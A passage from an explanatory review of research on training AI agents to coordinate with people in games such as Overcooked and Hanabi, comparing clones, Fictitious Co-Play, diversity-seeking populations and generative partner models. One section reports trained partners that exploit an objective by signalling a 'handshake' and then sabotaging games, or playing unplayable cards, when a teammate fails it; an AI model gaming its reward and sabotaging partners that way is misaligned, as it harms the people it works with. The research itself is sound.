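| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

In the last three kitchens, varied starting points recovered most of the score that ordinary agents lost with unfamiliar partners. Most of that loss therefore came from unfamiliar situations rather than incompatible conventions, which makes the noise explanation more plausible than it seemed in 2019.

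These scores, however, come from programs playing with other programs. In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, ordinary self-play agents coordinated almost perfectly with one another, but people had done better with PPO_BC than with self-play agents. People evidently do things that none of the self-play agents do, and some of those things still cause agents trained with a clone to fail. When Gessler and colleagues tested the 2019 agents in Cramped Room with plates left on several counters, even the clone-trained ones stood in corners or repeatedly picked up and put down the same onion.

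Noise probably accounts for part of the clone's benefit, but these experiments can't show how much. A direct test would compare the clone with a partner that acts just as randomly but is not based on human data.

### Models that "need not even be accurate"

Carroll and colleagues also proposed training an agent with a population that includes several human models. They wrote that the models "need not even be accurate" as long as together they cover the range of things people do. They compared this to domain randomisation, in which engineers train a robot in many simulated worlds that differ in properties such as friction, so that the real world is one more variation.

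The corridor example shows how inaccurate models of people can be enough to train an agent that works well with a real person. Suppose the copying agent, which practised only with partners who always kept left or always kept right, meets a person who keeps left five times and then right five times. Neither kind of training partner behaves like this person, but the agent fails only at the switch and scores 9 out of 10. An agent that always kept left would score 5.

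A single clone falls well short of covering the ways people play. Yu and colleagues compared the 2019 human games in three of the kitchens with games played by learned models of humans, and found that people did things the models did not.

### Twenty clones instead of one

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, trained agents with populations of 20 clones in four new kitchens. They would have liked one clone per person, but nobody had played enough for that, so all 20 clones learned from the same games and differed only in the random starting values of their networks. Agents trained with 20 clones still did better than agents trained with one, both in average score with unfamiliar simulated partners and in a set of awkward situations, such as when a partner stops moving. This may be because the clones made different mistakes in situations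 the data did not cover, so an agent could not learn to rely on any one clone's mistakes.

More variety among training partners did not always help. Knott and colleagues also wrote partners by hand that planned their tasks, took account of the other chef and paused as people do. In kitchens with unusual arrangements of objects, the version that best fitted the human data responded correctly 81 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the best clones. Yet agents trained with 20 hand-written partners did no better than agents trained with one, and sometimes did worse. Agents trained with clones generally did better than those trained with hand-written partners. The researchers suspect that the hand-written partners were so varied that the agent could not learn to play with them all.

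Knott and colleagues also started some practice games from situations in the human recordings. Agents trained with clones then coped better with awkward situations, but their average score with unfamiliar partners did not rise. No trained agent handled more than 65 per cent of the awkward situations correctly. The researchers made no comparison with real players, because real players' results in early trials varied too much to be informative without a very large sample.

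### Starting the clone from a competent cook

In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) tried to improve the clone itself. A clone normally starts as a network with random weights, so it has to learn both how to make soup and how people fall short of perfect play from a few human games. They started instead with a self-play agent that could already cook in many kitchens, and trained it further on human actions. They assumed only that people play more like an expert than like a random program, so the clone would need human data mainly to learn how people differ from the expert.

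They tested the idea by training clones on a simulated human's play, using one game from each of 20 kitchens. These clones received the full state of the kitchen instead of a short list of hand-picked features. An ordinary clone never delivered a soup, while one that started from the self-play agent came much closer to the simulated human's score. Yet by the usual measure, the two clones predicted the human's actions about equally well. People wait on about 55 per cent of steps because the game runs faster than they can react, and the ordinary clone did well on this measure mostly by predicting waiting.

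An agent trained with the ordinary clone did worse with the simulated human than a self-play agent did. Agents trained with the improved clones did best in almost all of the five test kitchens, though sometimes by a small margin. PPO_BC's success in 2019 may therefore have depended heavily on the 64 hand-picked numbers, which made its clone competent enough to be worth training with.

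## A population of self-play agents in place of human data (2021)

If a clone helps mainly because it does things the learner would not do, partners that don't imitate people might help just as much. Strouse and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tested this idea with a method called Fictitious Co-Play (FCP). Their agent trained with 96 artificial partners and no recordings of people, yet it scored higher with real people than an agent trained with a clone.

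### How Fictitious Co-Play works

The first three steps build the partner population, and the fourth trains the cooperator.

1. Create 32 agents that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights of their networks. Train each one with copies of itself for a billion steps.
2. Save a copy of each agent, called a checkpoint, every 10 million steps.
3. Keep three checkpoints of each agent: the untrained network, the fully trained one, and the one whose score came closest to half the final score.
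4. Freeze these 96 policies. Train a new agent by reinforcement learning, drawing one of the 96 at random as its partner in each episode.

The population takes no more compute to train than 32 ordinary self-play agents, because training the strong partners also produces the weak ones. The new agent's network also has a memory of the episode so far.

The seeds are meant to produce different conventions, such as keeping left or right in the corridor. The rarer a convention is, the more seeds are needed to be likely to include it, and no number is enough if self-play never produces it. If half of all training runs end up keeping right, a set of 32 will almost certainly include some that do. If only 5 per cent keep right, the chance that none in the set does is 19 per cent with 32 runs (0.95³²) and 81 per cent with four.

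The checkpoints differ in skill. A fully trained partner does its share of the cooking, while an untrained one does almost nothing useful and may get in the way. The new agent therefore has to learn when to rely on its partner and when to do the work itself.

### What happens without the checkpoints

Strouse and colleagues measured how much the checkpoints helped by training another agent with only the 32 fully trained partners. They also varied the size of the partners' networks and whether the networks had a memory. The table gives the average number of soups delivered in 540 steps with three kinds of unfamiliar partner.

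| Test partner | FCP | FCP without checkpoints | Varied networks, no checkpoints | Varied networks and checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 9.9 |
| New self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| Untrained networks | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 8.4 |

Varying the networks helped only when the population had no checkpoints. A third of FCP's training partners were untrained networks, so the drop from 8.6 to 1.0 with untrained partners is less surprising. The result with the human proxy is better evidence, because none of the partners in the population were fitted to human play.

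The partners' range of skill also mattered more than their number. Trained with only 12 policies from four seeds, FCP delivered 8.4 soups with the human proxy, far more than the agent trained with 32 experts. Deliveries rose to 10.6 with 32 seeds, then levelled off at 10.4 with 64 and 10.8 with 128.

### Frozen partners and partners that train together

A frozen partner still responds to what it sees, but its habits are fixed. If the new agent always keeps left in the corridor, it will continue to collide with partners that keep right. The new agent can improve its score only by working out which kind of partner it has met.

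The obvious alternative is to train the whole population together. Suppose 20 of 32 agents keep left, 12 keep right, and the agents meet at random. A left-keeper passes successfully about 62 per cent of the time and a right-keeper about 38 per cent, so the right-keepers gain by switching. Each switch makes keeping right less rewarding for the rest. Some agents may learn to copy their partner instead, but either way the population soon has no agents that always keep right. Carroll and colleagues had warned that agents trained together might also settle on "opaque coordination strategies" that fail when a person doesn't follow them.

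FCP prevents this drift by training the partners separately, so that training does not push them toward shared conventions, and then freezing them, so that they cannot adapt to the new agent.

### Playing with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues compared FCP with agents trained through self-play, in a co-trained population of 32, or with a human clone. They recruited 114 people online, who each played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, with agents from every training method. Participants earned 10 cents for each soup. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred.

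FCP teams delivered the most soups overall, and people preferred FCP to every alternative. The table shows each of FCP's leads divided by its standard error, which measures how much the lead could vary by chance. A result of about 2 or more is usually considered statistically significant.

| FCP compared with | Lead in soups delivered | Lead in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | 12.3 | 4.9 |
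| Co-trained agents | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| Clone-trained agent | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| FCP without checkpoints | 14.4 | 3.0 |

The lead over the clone-trained agent in soups delivered is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the lead in people's preference only just reached significance (p = .047). People also preferred the clone-trained agent to the co-trained ones (p = .003), although the two did not differ significantly in soups delivered. Training with a human model may therefore make an agent more pleasant to play with in ways that the score does not measure.

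The last row suggests that freezing partners is not enough by itself. FCP beat the agent trained with 32 frozen experts by a larger margin than it beat the co-trained agents, so a frozen population without weak members may be worse than a co-trained one.

Records of the games suggest some reasons why FCP did well. People stood still most of the time, which a skilled self-play partner rarely does but an untrained or half-trained one may. FCP moved on 35 per cent of steps, and it moved more than any other agent in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. This suggests that people blocked its way less often. Where there were two pots, FCP used its favourite about 55 per cent of the time, close to the 57 per cent for people. The other agents all strongly favoured one pot.

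### Does this make human data unnecessary?

The clone that FCP beat had little training data. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen and split them between this clone and the human proxy. That left the clone with about two and a half games per kitchen, roughly a third as many as Carroll and colleagues' clone had. Even so, Strouse and colleagues saw no noticeable difference in performance between the two clones.

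FCP also used human data, though not in training. Strouse and colleagues chose the population size of 32 after testing different sizes with the human proxy.

FCP also outscored a clone-trained agent in a study with more human data. Loo, Gong and Meghjani (2023), in *A Hierarchical Approach to Population Training for Human-AI Collaboration*, built an agent that switches between several learned ways of responding to a partner. They compared it with FCP and with an agent trained on a clone of Carroll and colleagues' players. With 72 people in all five kitchens, their agent scored 19 points more than FCP and 64 more than the clone-trained agent, which puts FCP about 45 points, or more than two soups a game, ahead of the clone-trained agent. Their version of FCP used only 16 seeds, but it also rewarded the partners for behaving differently from one another, so the result can't be credited to the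 original method alone.

Liang and colleagues found the opposite with 80 people. In Counter Circuit, FCP averaged 26 points and the clone-trained agent 54. In a new kitchen where players could make onion or tomato soup, the averages were 34 and 85. FCP had only eight seeds in this study, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In Strouse and colleagues' tests with the human proxy, cutting the seeds from 32 to eight reduced deliveries only from 10.6 to 9.1. Liang and colleagues also trained their FCP agent for 100 million steps, a tenth as many as Strouse and colleagues, which may have lowered its scores too.

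An agent trained with a population designed for greater variety scored 76 in Counter Circuit, well above the clone-trained agent, but 64 in the new kitchen, where the clone-trained agent did much better. So a good artificial population can replace a single clone in the original kitchens, but it is less clear that it can when players have more ways to approach the task.

Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2019 study with clones, described FCP in the Alignment Newsletter as training an agent on a general task, playing with all sorts of partners, in the hope that playing with people is a special case. But such an agent never learns people's particular habits, which an agent trained with a human model could in theory use to work more efficiently. Shah suggested combining the approaches by training broadly first and then on the actual task. Strouse and colleagues also proposed combining varied partners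 with human-like ones.

### An untrained network is not a human beginner

Strouse and colleagues use the early checkpoints to represent less skilled players. But people who have never played Overcooked still know what a kitchen is for, so they read the instructions, head for the ingredients and try to help, even if they are slow or press the wrong key, while an untrained network has no aim. The half-trained checkpoint is probably closer to a beginner, but the researchers choose it by score alone. It might earn half the final score by doing every job slowly, or by doing some jobs well and not doing the others.

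An agent trained with these partners gets more practice covering for someone useless than helping someone who is slow but has a sensible plan. It may take over a job that the slow person was about to finish.

Beginners also improve. Half of the participants in Liang and colleagues' study described themselves as Overcooked novices, and scores rose as people played more games. A frozen partner doesn't improve during training, so the new agent gains nothing by giving it a chance to learn.

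An agent may still learn something about skill from the checkpoints that applies to people. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent in many kitchens with early, middle and late checkpoints of six self-play agents as partners. A simple classifier could identify the partner's training stage from the agent's internal activity more often than chance, and its accuracy improved during the episode. When the researchers applied the classifier to games with people, its estimates loosely matched how much experience the players said they had.

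The agent also acted differently with partners of different skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained. If the partner was poorly trained, it tended to use the pot that needed only one more onion, which ensured that at least one soup would cook. Zhang and colleagues also trained the agent to predict what would happen next, so the checkpoints may not be the only reason it adapted.

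### Partners that all want the same thing

Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that FCP may produce poor partners if the game's reward does not match how people approach the task. Every partner in the population learned from the same reward, so the partners have the same goal and differ only in how they pursue it and how well, with early checkpoints being less skilled.

Yu and colleagues showed a weakness of FCP in a kitchen that accepted both onion and tomato soup. The tomatoes were further away, so every partner in the FCP population learned to make only onion soup, and the FCP agent did the same. When its partner began a tomato soup, as a person who dislikes onions might, the agent added onions and ruined the soup. Training more partners from different random seeds would probably not help, because self-play favors the faster recipe.

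### Games with more conventions

Strouse and colleagues also emphasise a second limit, population size. Thirty-two seeds were enough for Overcooked, but a more complex game might need an unrealistic number. A game with ten independent conventions, each with two options, has 1,024 possible combinations, and 32 agents can represent at most about 3 per cent of them. A learner could still cope if it learned to recognise each convention separately, but the method does not ensure that it will.

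Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, tested FCP in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on a limited number of hints, so they need to share an understanding of what each hint implies. The researchers trained the agent with 144 partners, four checkpoints from each of 36 seeds, then tested it with human proxies fitted to a large collection of online games.

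In the two-player game, FCP averaged 14.0 points, compared with 10.2 for self-play and 19.4 for an agent trained with a clone of human players. In the three-player game, FCP and the clone-trained agent scored almost the same, at 11.6 and 11.9. Dizdarević and colleagues trained only one FCP agent for each version because training takes a lot of computation. They did not vary the size of the population, so a larger population might have done better. The lack of human data cannot fully explain FCP's two-player score, because an agent trained by another method that also used no human data averaged 21.0.

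## Populations built to differ in strategy, preferences and human limits

Two self-play runs with different random seeds may still settle on the same convention, and the cooperator learns little from a partner that duplicates another. Later researchers therefore made partners differ on purpose. Some rewarded partners for being unlike one another, while others built in differences found among people, such as preferences and reaction times.

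### Rewarding partners for different trajectories

A trajectory is the full record of situations and actions in an episode. Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in a short paper called *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed a method, TrajeDi, that pushes the partners' trajectories apart. It trains n partners and a common best response (BR) together, to maximise

J(BR, BR) + Σ [ J(BR, πᵢ) + J(πᵢ, πᵢ) ] + α × JSD(π₁, …, πₙ)

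The J terms are expected returns, so every partner has to play well with its own copy and with the best response. The last term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the partners' trajectories differ, and α sets its weight. It is built from entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

An outcome that is certain has entropy 0, and a fair coin flip has entropy ln 2, or about 0.69. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the entropy of the partners' combined distribution minus the average of their separate entropies. According to *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (2023), the first term encourages the partners to cover many trajectories between them, and the second keeps their trajectories from overlapping.

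Lupu, Hu and Foerster tested the idea in a game in which one player picks a row of a ten-by-ten grid and the other picks a column. Ten cells are worth 1 point. Eight of these lie on a diagonal, so players who aim for different ones score almost nothing. The other two are in the first column, so a player who picks that column scores whether the partner picks the first row or the second. Two partners can behave differently and still suit the same teammate only if they use those two cells. The best responses trained with TrajeDi reliably found the shared column and scored just as well when paired with best responses from other runs. Without the diversity term, a best response to two partners did no better in cross-play than an agent trained alone.

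In the longer paper of the same name, Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) moved on to Hanabi. They started with agents trained by Other-Play, a method that uses a game's symmetries to rule out arbitrary conventions. In cross-play, where agents from separate runs play together, these agents averaged 23.65 points out of 25. Training a best response to a pool of such agents raised the average only to 23.66, and adding the trajectory term raised it to 24.09. However, the test only paired programs built in the same way.

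Trajectories can also differ in trivial ways. Suppose two partners play a 100-step game identically, except that one always opens by stepping left and the other by stepping right. They never produce the same trajectory, so their divergence is 0.69, the highest possible for two partners. TrajeDi has a setting that compares actions one step at a time, which cuts the figure for this pair to about 0.007. But even with this setting, two chefs who do the same job by different routes still count as different.

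When Loo and colleagues used the divergence term in Overcooked, their 16 partners formed clearly incompatible groups in three of the five kitchens. The groups were less distinct in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, perhaps because those kitchens allow fewer styles of play.

### The entropy of the average policy

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, used a simpler measure. Their method, MEP, averages the partners' action probabilities in each situation and takes the entropy of that average. Each partner trains with a copy of itself and receives the game reward plus a bonus of −α ln π̄(a), where π̄(a) is the average probability of the action it took. An action the population takes 10 per cent of the time earns a bonus of 2.3α, and one it takes 90 per cent of the time earns 0.1α.

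The corridor is an example with two partners and two actions. The table shows the divergence for a single pass, and its last column shows the average score over ten passes when each partner is paired with a copy of itself.

| Partner 1 | Partner 2 | Population entropy | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Score with own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | Always left | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Always left | Always right | 0.69 | 0.69 | 10 |
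| Left 80% of the time | Right 80% of the time | 0.69 | 0.19 | 6.8 |
| Tosses a coin | Tosses a coin | 0.69 | 0 | 5 |

The last three rows have the same population entropy, even though the two coin-tossers are identical to each other. Only the game reward favours the pair with opposite habits.

In Overcooked, random play can raise the entropy even further. Zhao and colleagues trained five partners in a game with six actions. If each partner always chose the same action in a given situation, the entropy could not exceed ln 5, or 1.61. In Counter Circuit, it was 0.99 without the bonus and 1.79 at the two highest bonus weights they tried, almost exactly the entropy of six equally likely actions. At those weights, some of the measured variety must have come from partners choosing actions at random.

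Zhao and colleagues first considered a fuller measure, the average entropy of the partners' policies plus the average KL divergence between every pair. This measure has no upper limit, because the KL divergence is infinite if one partner never takes an action that another sometimes takes. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the population size. They proved that population entropy is never higher than the fuller measure. The fuller measure equals the average of −ln πⱼ(a) over all pairs, with the action a drawn from πᵢ. An average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so the fuller measure is at least the entropy of the average policy. In the third row of the table, the fuller measure is 0.92 and population entropy is 0.69.

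### Practising more with difficult partners

MEP also makes the cooperator train more often with partners it scores poorly with. A cooperator that trains for the highest average return may otherwise concentrate on partners who are easy to work with. Zhao and colleagues therefore ranked the partners from easiest to hardest by the cooperator's current return with them, and made the chance of playing with a partner proportional to its rank raised to a power β. If the cooperator scores 200, 120 and 40 with three partners, their ranks are 1, 2 and 3. With β = 1, it plays one-sixth, one-third and one-half of its games with them, respectively. Setting β to 0 makes all partners equally likely.

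As β increases, training comes closer to maximising the cooperator's lowest return with any partner in the population. If a person plays almost exactly like one of those partners, the cooperator's return with that person should be at least close to that minimum. However, a partner may be difficult only because it plays badly. The population includes early checkpoints, and extra practice with an untrained network may teach the cooperator little.

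The evidence for this kind of sampling is mixed. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with the human proxy, removing either the entropy bonus or the extra practice with difficult partners lowered scores. Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 36 partners and a cooperator with memory. In Counter Circuit, the cooperator averaged 110 points with equal sampling and 97 with extra practice. In the other two kitchens, the difference was less than 5 points.

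### Incompatible partners and sabotage

If two partners can swap teammates without losing points, the differences between them don't matter to the cooperator. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) builds this idea into CoMeDi, a method that adds partners one at a time. Each new partner trains to score well with a copy of itself and badly with the existing partner it is most compatible with.

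Sarkar and colleagues justify the rule by imagining that each person plays with the best-matching partner in the population. Adding a new partner raises the average score by at least

p × [ J(π_new, π_new) − J(π_new, π*) ]

where π* is the most compatible existing partner and p is the share of people who play like the new one. If the population has only a left-keeper and 30 per cent of people always keep right, adding a right-keeper gains at least 0.3 × (10 − 0), or 3 points.

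Nobody knows p during training, so the method drops it and maximises only the part in brackets, which creates a loophole. A corridor agent could keep left like the others but take a step back before the first pass. If the other agent also steps back, they score 10 out of 10. If not, the first agent blocks the corridor for the rest of the episode and they score 0. The part in brackets is 10, the same as for an agent that really keeps right, but no person plays this way and the population has gained no new way of passing.

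Sarkar and colleagues call the opening signal a handshake. They describe an Overcooked chef that puts a plate in an odd place and watches whether its teammate picks it up. A copy of the chef picks up the plate, and the two cook normally. If the plate stays where it is, the chef sabotages the game. In Hanabi, partners trained in a similar way play unplayable cards to end the game early. One remedy in Hanabi is to reinterpret a stranger's moves as those of a familiar teammate with different hidden cards, but this can't work in Overcooked because both players see everything.

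CoMeDi's remedy is mixed-play. In some practice episodes, the moves at first come at random from games with a copy and games with an existing partner. At a random moment, without any signal, the episode switches to ordinary self-play, and only the rewards from then on count towards training. A failed handshake therefore no longer shows that the teammate will remain a stranger, and sabotage may ruin a game the agent is about to be rewarded for. The full objective is

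J(π_new, π_new) − α J(π_new, π*) + β J_mixed(π_new, π*)

Sarkar and colleagues varied β, the weight of mixed-play, in a small game called Balance Beam. Two players on a line of five spaces must both move every turn, and they score by landing on the same space. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The first partner resembled a hand-written player that favoured the right, so a useful second partner would suit a player that favoured the left.

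| Weight of mixed-play | Score with own copy | Score with first partner | Games with first partner in which a player stepped off | Score with left-favouring player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 1.23 |

The partner that scored lowest with the first one looks the most different from it, partly because of sabotage. The partner trained with a weight of 0.5 scored perfectly with a copy of itself and achieved the best score with the left-favouring player. At a weight of 1, the new partner played perfectly with the first in 24 per cent of games, so it was too similar.

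Mixed-play also helped cooperators play with people. In Coordination Ring, 25 participants averaged 3.68 with a CoMeDi cooperator and 2.48 with one whose partners had trained without mixed-play. They averaged 2.24 with a cooperator whose partners were rewarded for choosing different actions, and 2.08 with a self-play agent. CoMeDi's lead over each of the three was highly significant (p < .001), and it narrowly beat an expert human partner, with whom participants averaged 3.25 (p = .045). The cooperators learned by playing with copies of themselves while also imitating the partners' moves, whereas most others in this field practise with the population.

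Sarkar and colleagues then checked which of CoMeDi's eight conventions people had used. They could match just under half of 5,000 recorded situations to a particular convention. Of the matched situations, half fitted the first convention, which was ordinary self-play, 25 per cent fitted the third and 15 per cent the eighth. Incompatible training had found some strategies that people use, but three of the eight conventions hardly appeared.

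### Partners with private preferences

In all these methods, the partners are still trained to get a high score. People may also want something else, like the player in the previous section who wanted to make tomato soup. Yu and colleagues' method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), gives each partner a private reward based on events in the game. In the kitchens with only onions, for example, picking up a plate is worth 0 or 10 points, and putting an onion in the pot is worth −10, 0 or 10. A partner that gets points only for plates will keep fetching them whether or not there is soup to serve. Each partner trains alongside a helper that is rewarded for the ordinary score and can't see the private reward.

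Yu and colleagues proved that for any policy that depends only on the current situation, there is a hidden reward that makes the policy part of an equilibrium, in which neither the partner nor the helper could gain by changing alone.

The proof starts with any policy for the partner and works backwards to a reward for which that policy is best. It gives the helper its best response to the policy and treats the helper as a fixed part of the game. It also assumes that the partner gets a small bonus for acting randomly. The partner's best policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value, so the values can be calculated from the probabilities, and a suitable reward from the values. For a single pass in the corridor, suppose a person keeps left with probability 0.9. With a randomness bonus of weight 1, that is the best policy if going left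 earns 0 and going right earns ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2.

The lemma doesn't cover people who learn, because their actions depend on the past as well as the present. For example, someone might start on the left and change sides after two collisions. The lemma also doesn't guarantee that the hidden reward will be simple. HSP searches only weighted sums of listed events, and a person who likes to stay in one corner of the kitchen may not fit any of these sums.

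To build the population, Yu and colleagues drew 36 sets of weights at random and trained a partner for each. Many of the partners turned out alike, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. The researchers therefore counted how often each event occurred in each partner's games. They started with a random partner and repeatedly added the one whose counts differed most from those already chosen, until they had 18. The other 18 members of the population were checkpoints of six MEP agents.

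Removing near-duplicates from the 36 biased partners raised the cooperator's average score with the human proxy from 139 to 160 in Coordination Ring and from 84 to 107 in Counter Circuit, even though it made the population smaller.

*Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) combines private rewards with TrajeDi. The method trains a separate TrajeDi population under each of several modified rewards, then chooses the action that most of the resulting best responses would take.

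Partners with such different aims are hard to learn from. With 50 or 100 games running in parallel, HSP's training became unstable and in three kitchens broke down, so Yu and colleagues ran 300. In *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) instead changed the cooperator, which switches between several learned skills as it observes its partner. Training rewards it for keeping those skills distinct. They report that it coordinates better than earlier methods, including with real people.

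### Partners with human reaction times

In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) pointed out that a list of preferences reflects what its designer thought of. They proposed using physical limits instead, because a person's reaction time is easier to measure than a hidden preference. Their partners all pursue the same reward, but each has its own delays and limits of perception.

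One study used a version of Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft between two flags. One player fires the main engine and the other fires the side thrusters, so neither can land alone. A simulated partner takes 80–110 milliseconds on average to process what it sees and another 60–80 milliseconds to press a key. After acting, it needs 120–150 milliseconds before it can act again. The delays vary from one action to the next, with occasional long lapses, as people's do.

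The partners also miss small changes. If a partner with a 10 per cent threshold last registered a speed of 1, it continues to perceive 1 until the speed falls to 0.9 or rises to 1.1. Thresholds across the population range from 7 to 11 per cent for speed and from 4.5 to 8 per cent for tilt, with adjustments near zero speed and near upright.

In a pilot study, 20 people who were new to the game each played ten solo games. The researchers compared their play with that of 45 constrained and 45 unconstrained agents on 22 features. They measured the difference by energy distance, which is 0 when two groups have identical distributions. The distance from the human group was 4.12 for the constrained agents and 7.41 for the unconstrained ones. Two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart, and 95 per cent of such splits gave a distance between 0.57 and 3.03. The limits therefore made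 the agents more human-like, but still distinguishable from people.

| | People | Constrained agents | Unconstrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Average main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Average time to correct a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |

People also varied much more than the constrained agents. The standard deviation of their main-engine presses was 171 milliseconds, compared with 49 for the agents. The agents therefore behave roughly like people but cover too little of the human range. This is a serious shortcoming in a training population, because the cooperator may never encounter behaviour like that of more unusual people during training.

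Simmons and colleagues then trained a cooperator with 45 constrained partners and tested it with new partners of four kinds. When it and an FCP cooperator played with the same partners, of kinds that neither had trained with, their scores were statistically indistinguishable. The first cooperator averaged 203 with new constrained partners and 267 with the other three kinds, while the FCP cooperator fell from 280 with new partners of its own kind to 233 with the rest. Comparing these changes favors the first cooperator, because constrained partners were the hardest for every cooperator to play with and its score therefore had more room to rise with other kinds.

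These were all tests with programs. A trial in which 100 people would play with each kind of cooperator was still to come. It should also show whether rankings from cross-play hold with people.

### Gains with people and gains with programs

Yu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of these populations with real players. They recruited 60 volunteers, over 90 per cent of whom had never played Overcooked, and assigned 12 to each of five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the four agents, then played 24 games aiming for the highest possible score. All the agents had trained with 36 partners. The table gives their average scores with people across both starting positions.

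| Kitchen | FCP | TrajeDi | MEP | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 330 | 324 | 327 | 327 |
| Coordination Ring | 183 | 181 | 188 | 187 |
| Counter Circuit | 123 | 109 | 136 | 157 |
| Distant Tomato | 336 | 322 | 328 | 319 |
| Many Orders | 317 | 324 | 321 | 383 |

TrajeDi's advantage in Hanabi did not carry over to playing Overcooked with people, where it scored below FCP in four of the five kitchens. This was an imperfect test of the original method, because Yu and colleagues trained the cooperator after the partners instead of alongside them.

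MEP's lead over FCP was 13 points in Counter Circuit, less than one soup, and the two were within 8 points elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues had found a clearer advantage in their own test on Mechanical Turk, where MEP had the highest average of the agents across the original five kitchens, about level with two people playing together. But in their proxy tests, they had trained FCP with only 10 seeds, compared with 32 in the original study. When the populations are the same size, rewarding entropy seems to add little to how well the agents play with people.

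HSP's gains are larger in only two kitchens. In Counter Circuit, it beat MEP by about one soup per game and was the only agent that could pass onions across the counter from either side. This advantage did not appear in tests with the human proxy, where both agents averaged between 107 and 110. In Many Orders, which has three pots, HSP took 5.6 soups per game from the middle pot, while the other agents took two or fewer.

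The opposite happened in Distant Tomato, the kitchen that inspired the method. With a scripted partner that only placed tomatoes, HSP scored 278 and the other agents between 16 and 23. With people, HSP had the lowest average of the four, although scores varied so much that the difference means little. When an agent keeps using onions, people trying to score highly can give up on tomatoes and cook onions too. HSP was still the better helper when people stuck with tomatoes. It was the only agent that added a tomato correctly to a partly filled pot, and it spoiled about half as many soups as the others. In the free-play rankings, people preferred HSP in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where they ranked MEP higher.

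Evidence from human play therefore supports private preferences more strongly than entropy or trajectory differences, but HSP did not rely on preferences alone. Half of its population came from MEP, and replacing that half with more biased partners lowered its score with the proxy in Counter Circuit from 107 to 97. CoMeDi also has a clear result with people, but its study did not include FCP, MEP or HSP, so it is unclear whether incompatible partners or partners with preferences prepare an agent better.

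## Partners drawn from a generative model or written by a language model

A population of 36 partners gives a cooperator 36 fixed styles to practise with, and a person may not play like any of them. Two newer methods generate partners instead of training them one by one. GAMMA (Liang et al., 2024) learns a continuous range of styles from recorded games and draws new partners from it. PopGen uses a language model to describe styles in words and write a program for each.

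### How GAMMA learns a range of styles

GAMMA is built on a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder summarises a player's behaviour in a recorded game as a short list of numbers called the latent variable, z. The decoder takes z and the game so far, and gives the probability of each possible next action. Nobody has to label playing styles, because z is the decoder's only information about the rest of the game and so comes to hold whatever helps most with prediction, such as whether the player passes onions over the counter.

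Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), who extended GAMMA in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, give the quantity that training maximises for a game τ:

Σ ln p(aₜ | z, play before t) − β × KL( q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I) )

The first part is higher when the decoder predicts the player's actions well. In the second, q is the encoder's output, a small spread of likely values for z rather than a single point. N(0, I) is a bell curve centred on zero in every dimension, and β sets how heavily q is penalised for departing from it. The penalty keeps the styles close together around zero, so a random draw from the bell curve usually decodes into a competent partner. Without it, the encoder could put each game in its own isolated spot, and the decoder would learn nothing about the gaps. Chaudhary and colleagues used 16 numbers for z and trained on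 100,000 games between artificial players.

The latent variable z addresses a weakness of ordinary cloning. In the earlier junction example, a clone that made a new choice at every step almost never behaved like a real driver. An autoencoder can draw z once and keep it for the whole episode, so that negative values give a driver who always goes and positive values give one who always yields. A value near zero might give a driver who hesitates and then commits, as some people do, or one who unrealistically switches at every step.

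### Steering the model with a few human games

Liang and colleagues trained autoencoders on data from artificial players, from people and from both. They had only 20 to 50 human games, which is few for learning a whole range of styles, so their best version learned from artificial players first. They then continued training it on the human games (fine-tuning). They also used the encoder to find where the human games fell among the latent styles, and drew the cooperator's practice partners from that region.

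Suppose z were a single number and most human games fell between 1.5 and 2.5. Only 6 per cent of draws from the standard bell curve land in that range. Drawing instead from a bell curve centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 raises the share to 68 per cent, which gives the cooperator about eleven times as much practice with human-like styles. A few dozen human games may be enough to locate the range, even if they are too few to train a good clone.

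### GAMMA with 80 people

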